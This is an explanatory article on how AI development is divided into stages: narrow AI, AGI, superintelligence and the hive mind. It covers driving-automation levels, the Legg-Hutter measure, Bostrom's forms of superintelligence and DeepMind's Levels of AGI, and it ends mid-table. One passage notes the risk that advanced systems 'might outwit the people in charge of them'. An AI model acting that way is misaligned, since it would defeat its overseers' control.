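# Stages of Artificial Intelligence and the Idea of a Hive Mind

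## Why the development of AI is divided into stages

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as translating a letter, driving a car or proving a theorem. Many writers divide its past and expected future into stages. The best-known division has three: narrow AI, which performs well in one task or a few related ones; artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most cognitive tasks; and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds people across virtually all of them. Some writers add a hive mind, in which many minds or AI systems share so much that the group acts as one.

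These stages are conventions. Researchers, companies and regulators set the boundaries for their own purposes and in different places, so two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about which stage it belongs to.

### Some basic terms

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. One example is GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026. Training is the process that sets the parameters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, describes the usual method. The developer has the model predict text from a huge collection of human writing, adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors, and then trains the model further on instructions and on tasks that carry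 a reward. After that, the parameters stay fixed unless the developer trains the model again. A model in use can keep notes, but its conversations do not change its parameters.

An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own context and memory. Two people asking the same chatbot questions at the same time are using two instances of one model. An operator can copy an instance exactly, including its memory, or pause it and resume it later, which an employer can't do with a human employee.

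An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on its surroundings. If told to book a train ticket, it might open a browser, compare fares and pay. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term, and even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI writes of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, focuses on the model directing its own process and tool use. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide work, exchange messages or compete. For example, one agent might write a program while another tests it.

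A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare one system with another. Lassiter and Bent describe a common one for agents that have to find their way through a building. A failed trial scores zero. A successful trial scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route the agent took, so an agent that walks 20 metres where 10 would have done scores 0.5. The final score is the average over all trials. It is a precise measure of how well an agent finds its way through buildings, but it doesn't measure other abilities, such as drafting a contract. This makes it difficult to use such a benchmark to judge whether a system has reached a stage that depends on "most cognitive tasks".

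### The parts of a stage scheme

A stage scheme divides AI into classes ordered by some property, called the criterion. It also needs a threshold, which is how much of that property a system must have to enter the next class, and a rule that sets who judges whether a system has passed the threshold and on what evidence. Schemes usually include the classes and the criterion, but the threshold is often vague and the rule is often missing.

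The levels of driving automation have all four parts. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued its standard *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* in 2014. The 2021 edition sorts the automated features of road vehicles into six levels.

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Fallback if the system fails or reaches its limits | Conditions |
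|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | No limit |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A user who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
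| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | No limit |

The levels of driving automation differ in which jobs the system takes over from the person. At Level 3, it takes over watching the road. At Level 4, it also takes over the fallback, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder when a sensor fails. Level 5 removes the limits on where and when the system can drive.

SAE International's levels of driving automation are "assigned, rather than measured". The manufacturer normally assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do. According to the standard, no complete set of tests could determine the level. A feature designed for Level 5 therefore stays at Level 5 after it meets a road it cannot handle. Similarly, a person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still, under the scale, the one who must be ready to take over.

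SAE International calls its levels of driving automation "nominal, rather than ordinal": Level 4 is not better or more sophisticated than Level 2, nor does it have to arrive later. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades. The levels also combine two separate questions, who does the driving and under what conditions, as the standard acknowledges. Level 4 therefore covers both a car that parks itself and a driverless vehicle that operates in a city centre. One car may offer features at several levels, but each feature has exactly one level, and fractions such as 2.5 are not allowed. The numbers do rank how much of the driving remains for a human, which is a much narrower measure than progress.

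Scales of this kind are older than the self-driving car. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, traces them to a ten-level scale that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea machines. AI researchers, however, copy the driving levels. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), the Google DeepMind paper that proposed "Levels of AGI", cites them as the precedent, on the grounds that a shared set of levels had made discussion of policy and progress clearer. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) offers five stages for AI that acts in the physical world, and compares the lowest to a car that only keeps its lane and the highest to a car that never needs human help.

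AI scales modelled on the levels of driving automation tend to keep the numbering but drop the rule for assigning levels. A car maker can decide whether the driver has to watch the road. "Competent AGI", as Morris and colleagues define it, roughly requires a model to perform at or above the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and whether it does is a question of fact. Somebody has to choose the tasks, find the adults and run the comparison, and Morris and colleagues concede that unambiguous classification will need a standardized benchmark. "Most cognitive tasks" also has no clear limits, whereas driving is a single, bounded activity.

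### Four kinds of criterion

Stages of AI are defined using four kinds of criteria. The first is breadth of ability, the range of tasks a system can handle, which separates narrow AI from AGI. The second is how well the system does those tasks compared with people, often expressed as a percentile of human workers. The third is the system's role or independence, meaning what it does and what it leaves to a person, as on the driving automation scale. The fourth is how systems are organised, whether as a single system, a team or some closer union.

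A system can rank high on one of these criteria and low on another. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, performs at the very top of the human range but can do nothing else. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) uses it to illustrate "Virtuoso Narrow AI", a label it takes from Morris and colleagues. Independence can also vary without any change in ability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has five levels, which run from a user who directs every action to a user who can only watch. It takes one example agent through all five with the same model, tools and request, changing only the design. A developer can therefore quickly move a system to a higher stage of autonomy without making it more capable, or deliberately keep a very capable system at the lowest stage.

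Even people trying to define AGI disagree about what qualifies. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of definition to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on graded levels of capability, the psychology of human intelligence, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under economic definitions, the claim could not be settled without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one person did all the scoring, so the exercise is a poor guide to whether today's systems qualify. But it shows that better systems alone will not end the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things.

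### What people use stages for

Forecasters need a specific event to date, and a stage gives them one. The date they give depends heavily on how the event is worded. Aguilera Briones cites surveys in which experts gave 2047 as the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and 2116 as the date by which the full automation of labour becomes as likely as not. The two events sound almost alike, but the experts' dates for them are 69 years apart. Both forecasts predate the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 and are no longer a sound basis for planning.

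Contracts need an even firmer definition, and the best-documented attempt to write one was abandoned. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a provision under which Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor and partner, would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. In 2019 OpenAI spoke of licensing its "pre-AGI technologies". Its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which gives a criterion and a loose threshold but no rule for deciding when AGI has been reached. According to press reports in December 2024, an agreement from the previous year set a financial threshold. OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems capable of earning its earliest investors the maximum profit due to them, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed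 that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

Just over four months later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports the company's view that the model likely marks the onset of AGI, alongside the charter's definition. Reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing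 term. That seems a little harsh as a general claim, since the term still names something researchers care about, but it is a fair description of how OpenAI used it here. Because the clause was gone, no panel had to check the statement, and OpenAI's payments did not depend on it.

Safety planners have a better reason to want stages, which let them agree on precautions before the systems that need them exist. Morris and colleagues intend each of their levels to come with its own list of risks and advice on how people should work with the system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* borrows the five levels of autonomy and calls for stricter controls as the user's role shrinks. However, precautions tied to a stage are only as good as the threshold that triggers them. A model that is excellent at breaking into computers but ordinary at most other things may never count as AGI, so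 a plan that takes effect only at AGI would miss it.

Stages also help to explain AI to the public. SAE International lists a "useful short-hand" among the purposes of its levels, and terms like "narrow AI" and "AGI" replace longer explanations. The shorthand does harm when it misleads people about what they themselves have to do. Lassiter and Bent report a study by Shome and colleagues in which some people who used AI agents misunderstood when a human had to take over. A driver who mistakes Level 2 for Level 3 makes the same error.

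### The hive mind

Most stage schemes rank individual AI systems by ability or autonomy, whereas the hive mind is an idea about how minds connect. Genewein and colleagues imagine that superintelligent systems might form collectives of very many, fairly similar instances that share knowledge continuously and cooperate to an extreme degree, like *Star Trek*'s Borg, who think and act as one. They also consider a market in which very different systems trade with one another. Close union is easier for software than for people because instances can pass on stored experience directly and, if they are copies of one model, even the raw adjustments produced by training. A group might do what no member could, even if no single instance became more capable. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running far faster than a person, would amount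 to a step from AGI to ASI. Yet they list group formation as a route to superintelligence, not as a separate stage. This leaves open whether linking minds creates a new stage or is only a way of reaching an existing one.

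## Narrow, general and superintelligent AI

### Where the three tiers come from

Writers described machines far cleverer than people decades before anyone used the term AGI. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) traces the idea to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a thinking machine "might think more intelligently than we do", and to the statistician I. J. Good. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

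Under that definition, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. Good concluded that ultraintelligent machines would design all the machines that came after them. This conclusion depends on the word "all" in the definition, because a machine that surpassed people at everything except engineering would not design better machines than they do.

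The term "artificial general intelligence" comes from Gubrud's (1997) paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, in which he argued that microscopic self-copying factories and advanced AI would make an armed peace between equal powers unstable. By AGI he meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can work in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle. Gubrud did not expect AI to spend long at human level, if it stopped there at all. "Merely to reproduce human intelligence", he wrote, is "probably to surpass human capability", because a computer that could reason like a person would also work without rest, and its owner could make copies without giving each one a 20-year education.

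Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, coined the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), which Legg co-wrote, recounts that he suggested it for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, published under that title in 2007. The book describes AGI as having a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, and as able to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built. The term therefore had two meanings from early on, because Gubrud defined AGI by its ability to replace a person at work and Goertzel by its ability to learn and understand itself. The 2026 paper omits the words "industrial or military" when quoting Gubrud, which makes his definition look closer to modern ones than it was.

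"Superintelligence" in its present sense owes most to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used the word for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains and argued that one would arrive in the first third of the 21st century. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) required it to vastly outperform those brains in "every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, requires only that the intellect be far above human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in *Superintelligence Reading Group*, a set of notes for people reading the book together), so a system that was ordinary at one or two things could still qualify.

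The blogger Tim Urban brought the three tiers to a large general audience in 2015, under the abbreviations ANI (artificial narrow intelligence), AGI and ASI. Academics outside computer science now use them as standard terms. For example, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) use these three levels of capability to explain AI to economists in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*.

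### Weak and strong AI

The distinction between weak and strong AI concerns a different question from the one between narrow and general AI, though many authors treat the two pairs of terms as synonyms. The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" in 1980. Weak AI is the view that a computer program is a useful tool for studying the mind, while strong AI is the view that a computer running the right program really has a mind and understands things. Searle rejected strong AI with a thought experiment called the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rule book. His answers look perfect to the people outside the room, but he understands none of them. Searle held that a computer is in the same position.

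Strong AI, in Searle's sense, depends on whether a system understands, not on how many tasks it can do. A chess program that truly understood chess would be strong AI, though narrow. A system that did every office job in the world without understanding anything would still be AGI, and Searle's objection would not apply to it. Gubrud recognized this in 1997, when he wrote that his AGI systems did not have to be "conscious".

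People often confuse narrow AI with weak AI, and AGI with strong AI. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists "Narrow AI (or Weak AI)" as one category. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University in the United States, uses superintelligence, AGI and strong AI as synonyms. A reader who confuses these terms may take Searle's argument as proof that AGI is impossible, when it is only about whether an AGI would understand what it was doing.

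### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Most definitions of the tiers use words such as "greatly" and "far", which set no threshold. Genewein and colleagues define AGI more specifically, as a system that performs at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first such system to already be superhuman at many of those tasks, because it will count as AGI only once its weaker abilities reach that level.

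The median adult can't read Mongolian or play the organ, so almost any competence at such specialised tasks is enough to meet a standard based on the median. That standard is demanding mainly for tasks that nearly everyone can do.

Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The ASI must also work about ten times faster or more. For a group of 30,000, that means beating 300,000 person-years of expert work within a year, in virtually every field. They compare the group to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. They chose a group because one ASI might consist of millions of instances, and this comparison avoids deciding whether those instances are one system or many.

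They place universal AI above ASI. It would perform as well on average across all tasks as any agent could, but no computer can run it, so it serves as a theoretical limit.

| Source | Term | Range of tasks | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine | All intellectual activities | Any person, however clever |
| Gubrud | AGI | Any phase of industrial or military operations | The person the work would otherwise need |
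| Bostrom, in 2009 | Superintelligence | Every significant cognitive domain | The best human brains |
| Genewein and colleagues | AGI | Most cognitive tasks | The median person |
| Genewein and colleagues | ASI | Virtually all tasks | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts |

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Universal AI comes from a mathematical definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) informally defined intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and then turned that definition into a formula.

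They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. The rewards define the goal, so a chess match or a school exam fits the same pattern.

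The formula adds up how well the agent does in every possible environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
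- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, which lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about a millionth.
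- $\sum$ means that the results for all environments in $E$ are added together, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the total, is the agent's intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation that fits the facts is preferable. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A more complicated formula also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

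The measure expresses the difference between narrow and general AI mathematically, and it ranks specialized systems very low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would score highly at chess, but it can do nothing else, and chess has little weight in the measure because it is complex. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have worked and usually repeats the best one. The basic learner scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

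The measure also shows why there is no natural border between the tiers. Suppose a weak agent scores 0.2 and a strong one scores 0.6. A builder can make a third agent that tosses a weighted coin at the start, then behaves like the strong agent with probability $p$ and like the weak one otherwise. Its score is $0.6p + 0.2(1-p)$, so the builder can produce any value between 0.2 and 0.6 by choosing $p$. Scores therefore form a continuum. Human level is one point on it, and the formula gives it no special status. Genewein and colleagues use this to justify loose definitions of AGI and ASI, since their purposes require only that the two lie far apart.

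The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to the weights in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They see no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones, since science finds both, from elementary particles to galaxies and from single cells to mammals. This is a good objection to using the formula as an actual measure, because different weights could rank the same two agents differently. It doesn't affect the continuum, because the coin-tossing argument works with any weights that have a finite sum.

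A more practical difficulty is that no program can compute $K(\mu)$ for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, which means a computer can get ever closer to the true value but never finish. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score, has the same problem. It starts by treating every computable environment as possible, gives simpler ones higher probability, updates these probabilities as it makes observations, and plans for the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues stress that AIXI is a method of learning, so it should be compared with a model's design and training method rather than with a finished model. They also note that a specialised program may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, since AIXI's advantage appears only when the tests are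 broad enough.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

A single score does not show what makes an intellect superior. In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence.

A speed superintelligence, as Pablo's *Speed superintelligence* describes it, has roughly the abilities of an ordinary person but thinks far more quickly. The outside world would seem very slow to such a system. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide to the relevant chapter, cites Bostrom's estimate that computer components can run ten million times faster than neurons.

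Bostrom defines collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" (quoted in EA Forum's *collective superintelligence*). It does best on work that can be divided into parts, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better.

Quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, however much time they have. Bostrom explains it by comparing people with other animals. A dog given more time could not produce a proof in geometry, and neither could a larger group of dogs.

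The forms suit different tasks. Ten people searching the internet for one fact may find it only a little sooner than one person would, but one person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. *Superintelligence 5* argues from such cases that a fast enough single mind could do anything a comparable group could, since it could work through the parts in turn and would spend less time communicating. A group may still have an advantage because its members bring different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind might also try several approaches in turn. Bostrom held that each form could eventually build the others, so that in the long run all three could accomplish the same things.

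The DeepMind threshold for ASI measures only results and speed, so any of the three forms could meet it.

### Three hard cases

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the easiest of the three to classify. It is far better than any person at this task but can do nothing else, so it is narrow AI, in the same tier as a spam filter. Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude it from ASI. A system's tier is therefore a poor guide to its importance, since a narrow system can change a whole science. Some definitions also fail to cover weak systems. O'Neill and colleagues define narrow AI as performing a single function "at human level or better", which leaves a program that does one job badly without a tier.

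A general chatbot is harder to classify. O'Neill and colleagues report that most experts still class ChatGPT as narrow, alongside voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, although some think current models have gone further. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane also call generative AI narrow. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, because a single model can summarise a contract, explain thermodynamics and correct a program, which is not a "single narrow function" in any ordinary sense. The work of the leading models in 2026 makes the label even less convincing. Genewein and colleagues list examples that include a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

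Whether such a chatbot is AGI depends on how much its weaknesses count. O'Neill and colleagues describe a jagged profile, strong in reading, writing and mathematics but poor at storing long-term memories. If AGI requires median performance on *most* cognitive tasks, a chatbot with a poor memory could still qualify. It falls short by the standard of Burnell and colleagues, who look for serious weaknesses in any basic mental ability because a system with even one would probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

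The third case is a system that performs at expert level, but no higher, in every field. It fails Good's test because it doesn't surpass any expert in that expert's own field. But no person is an expert in everything, so the system would outperform any individual in almost every field. It would match a heart surgeon at heart surgery, for example, and be far better at tax law, bridge design and medieval history. Whether it meets Bostrom's 2014 definition depends on whether it is compared with one person across all domains or with the best people in each domain. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. Copying complicates the classification further, since one instance would lose to tens of thousands of coordinated experts, but an equally large group of fast instances might not.

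Some problems are hard because information is missing, and greater intelligence may not supply it, which raises doubts about the top tier. Dominitz and Manski give the example of the main United States employment survey, to which about a third of households did not respond in July 2025. Surveying more households at the same response rate would not reveal how the missing ones differ. A researcher needs either a different kind of data, such as tax records, or an assumption about the people who did not answer. Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current approaches to AI will do better than people here. They may be underestimating a capable system's ability to find other data. But where the data do not exist, even an ASI could only guess, so "virtually all tasks" has to allow for exceptions where no person or system can do much better than others.

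### The proposed adaptive stage

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Kriuk (2026) proposes a new stage in the large gap between AlphaFold and AGI. Kriuk bases the stage on hyperparameters, the settings that people choose because the system does not learn them from its data, such as the number of layers in a neural network and the size of the adjustments during training. Kriuk counts at least fifty such choices in a typical project, and sometimes several hundred.

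Kriuk defines a system as having adaptive intelligence "to the extent that it requires no human-specified tunable hyperparameters", provided it still performs competitively on a diverse range of tasks. In the first of the four stages this gives, narrow systems, people choose many of the settings. Automated systems use a second program to tune those settings, but that program has settings of its own. Adaptive systems have no settings for people to tune, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk acknowledges that no system without hyperparameters exists yet.

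The argument for the new stage is that larger models can handle a broader range of tasks, but their structure has not become more flexible. A simple decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions, can solve some problems better than a language model with 70 billion parameters. The language model can attempt those problems, but it cannot turn itself into a decision tree, and people still have to choose how to prompt and fine-tune it. Kriuk concludes that greater scale produces "broader narrow intelligence" and will not lead to AGI by itself.

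Counting settings is more exact than judging whether a system is "flexible", and it could be a useful measure of how much human labour a system needs. Its serious flaw as a stage between narrow and general AI is that it classifies systems by how people built them, while the tiers on either side classify them by what they can do. If engineers tuned one model by hand and another tuned itself, Kriuk's scheme would put them in different stages even if they gave identical answers to every question. A model could even reach AGI in the DeepMind sense while its builders still chose hundreds of settings, and so skip the stage that is supposed to come before AGI. If an AI agent chose the settings instead of the engineers, the number of human choices would fall to zero, but the finished model might be just as rigid as before.

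### Better tools raise the human bar

AGI and ASI are both defined by comparison with human abilities, which change. Bostrom noted in 2009 that notepads, spreadsheets and visualisation software increase a person's effective intelligence. An accountant with a spreadsheet can do in an afternoon what once took a department a week, so a machine could outperform that department and still might not match the accountant.

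AI makes this problem much worse, because it is one of the tools. If the people in the comparison may use the AI system under test, they can copy its answers, and it will never be far ahead of them. In the extreme case, Genewein and colleagues argue, people could match an ASI at any task by first building an ASI and then asking it. They therefore give their imagined experts the technology of 2010 and only ten years to work, which they judge is too little to build an ASI first.

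A fixed date keeps the standard constant, but nobody can run the test, because it would require assembling 30,000 experts and taking away everything invented since 2010. The closest substitute is to pick problems that large research fields worked on for a decade with the tools of the time without solving, and see whether an AI system solves them within a year. Solving one such problem would make the system superhuman in one area, like AlphaFold. To count as ASI, it would have to succeed in nearly all areas.

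For AGI, Burnell and colleagues propose a practical comparison. They would give the same tasks, instructions and outside tools to the AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The comparison is not perfectly fair, because they would test the AI system together with any tools built into it. They concede that this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

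Genewein and colleagues also consider a definition that needs no fixed date, under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually as well alone as with help from a large group of people. Better tools for people would then matter only if they let people add something the system lacked. The researchers decided against this definition, partly because it may set the bar much higher and partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to the thinking, they would still have to decide which results were worth having.

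## Levels defined by performance and breadth

The three-tier scheme puts AlphaFold and a spam filter in the same class, because the bottom tier is defined only by how many things a system can do. A grid with breadth on one axis and performance on the other can separate them. The best-known grid is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which first appeared in November 2023. Its latest revision, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, dates from September 2025.

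### Six principles for defining AGI

Morris and colleagues started from nine existing definitions of AGI and drew six principles from their strengths and weaknesses.

The first is to define AGI by what a system can do rather than how it does it. This excludes Searle's demand for real understanding and the part of Gubrud's definition that compares a machine's complexity with the brain's. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody could apply a definition that required it.

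The second principle is to require both generality and performance. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that existing chatbots were already AGI because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a wide range of tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that attempts mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough.

The third principle is to require cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones. Metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask for help, and Morris and colleagues also include the ability to learn new skills. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests for AGI, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. A system without a body would fail that test however clever it was. Under this principle it could still qualify as AGI, though a robot body would make it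 more general.

The fourth principle is to judge a system's potential rather than its deployment, so a system able to do a job counts even if the law forbids its use. The fifth is to test tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score than exam questions. The last is to define a series of levels on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint.

Most of this is sensible, but judging a system's potential and testing it on realistic tasks can give different answers. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI, as "Expert" because it drew better than most people can. They add that it may have been only "Competent" in practice, since most users could not write the instructions needed to get its best work. Some people sold good instructions to others. An evaluator who tests the system with skilled users will therefore place it a level higher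 than one who tests it with ordinary users.

### The grid and its 2023 placements

The grid has six levels of performance and two columns for breadth. Narrow systems handle a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while general systems handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new ones. Morris and colleagues filled in the examples in September 2023 and described them as approximate.

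| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
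| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet (this would be ASI) |

The 2025 revision did not update these placements, so the table shows the field as it was in 2023. The revision did rename Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which Morris and colleagues think describes that level of ability better.

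To earn a rating, a general system must reach the threshold on most tasks, though it may do far better on some. The chatbots of 2023 wrote short essays and simple programs at the Competent level but were only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they counted as Emerging AGI overall. The paper's table also lists them as Competent Narrow AI for the few tasks they did well. Morris and colleagues suggest that developers publish this mix of ratings with each model. Users would learn much more from it than from the overall level.

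Levels can only be compared meaningfully if we know whether each system is rated as narrow or general AI. Siri is at Level 2 as a narrow system and ChatGPT is at Level 1 as a general one, but hardly anyone would call Siri more advanced.

The grid helps distinguish definitions of AGI that otherwise seem to describe the same thing. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition corresponds to Emerging AGI. Legg's, which requires the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, is closest to Competent AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work, fits Exceptional AGI, three levels above Emerging AGI. Two people may disagree about whether AGI has arrived only because they have different levels in mind.

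Morris and colleagues hesitate to set a figure, such as 90%, for how many tasks make up "most." They expect the right share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also leave open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be required. Nobody could list every task a general system might do, so they want a "living benchmark" that testers keep adding tasks to. This protects the test from developers who train their models on the questions, but a new task could also change a system's level.

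### A separate scale for autonomy

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance and breadth, on a scale of six levels. At Level 0, a person does everything. At the higher levels, AI is a tool that handles minor parts of a task (Level 1), a consultant that does substantial work when asked (Level 2), an equal collaborator (Level 3), an expert that leads while a person gives guidance (Level 4), and a fully autonomous agent (Level 5).

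Better performance "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, but people still choose which level to use. A driving school may want a car with no automation even when fully driverless cars are on sale. Narrow systems generally have to perform better than general ones to unlock the same role. For example, Morris and colleagues think AI is likely to work as a consultant once it is either an Expert Narrow AI or only an Emerging AGI. They reason that general systems perform unevenly across tasks, so an Emerging AGI may already be very good at the task someone consults it about.

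Keeping the scales apart also gives a better account of risk, because progress up the grid reduces some risks and increases others. An Expert AGI would probably make fewer mistakes than a Competent one, but it would also put more people out of work. Morris and colleagues expect the most extreme dangers at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system might outwit the people in charge of it.

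### Ten domains and a percentage

The grid does not include a test, but *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides one. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems from 0% to 100%, with AGI at 100%.

The score is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological model of human abilities developed through more than a century of statistical work on which test results tend to go together. It divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and each of these into many narrow ones. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Hendrycks and colleagues derive ten domains from the theory and give each one 10% of the total. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that they omit six physical or sensory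 abilities, including smell and touch, from the sixteen in one version of the theory. This fits their aim of measuring a mind rather than the quality of its sensors or limbs.

They then split each domain into smaller abilities, each worth a few percentage points, and described tasks to test them. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
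|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
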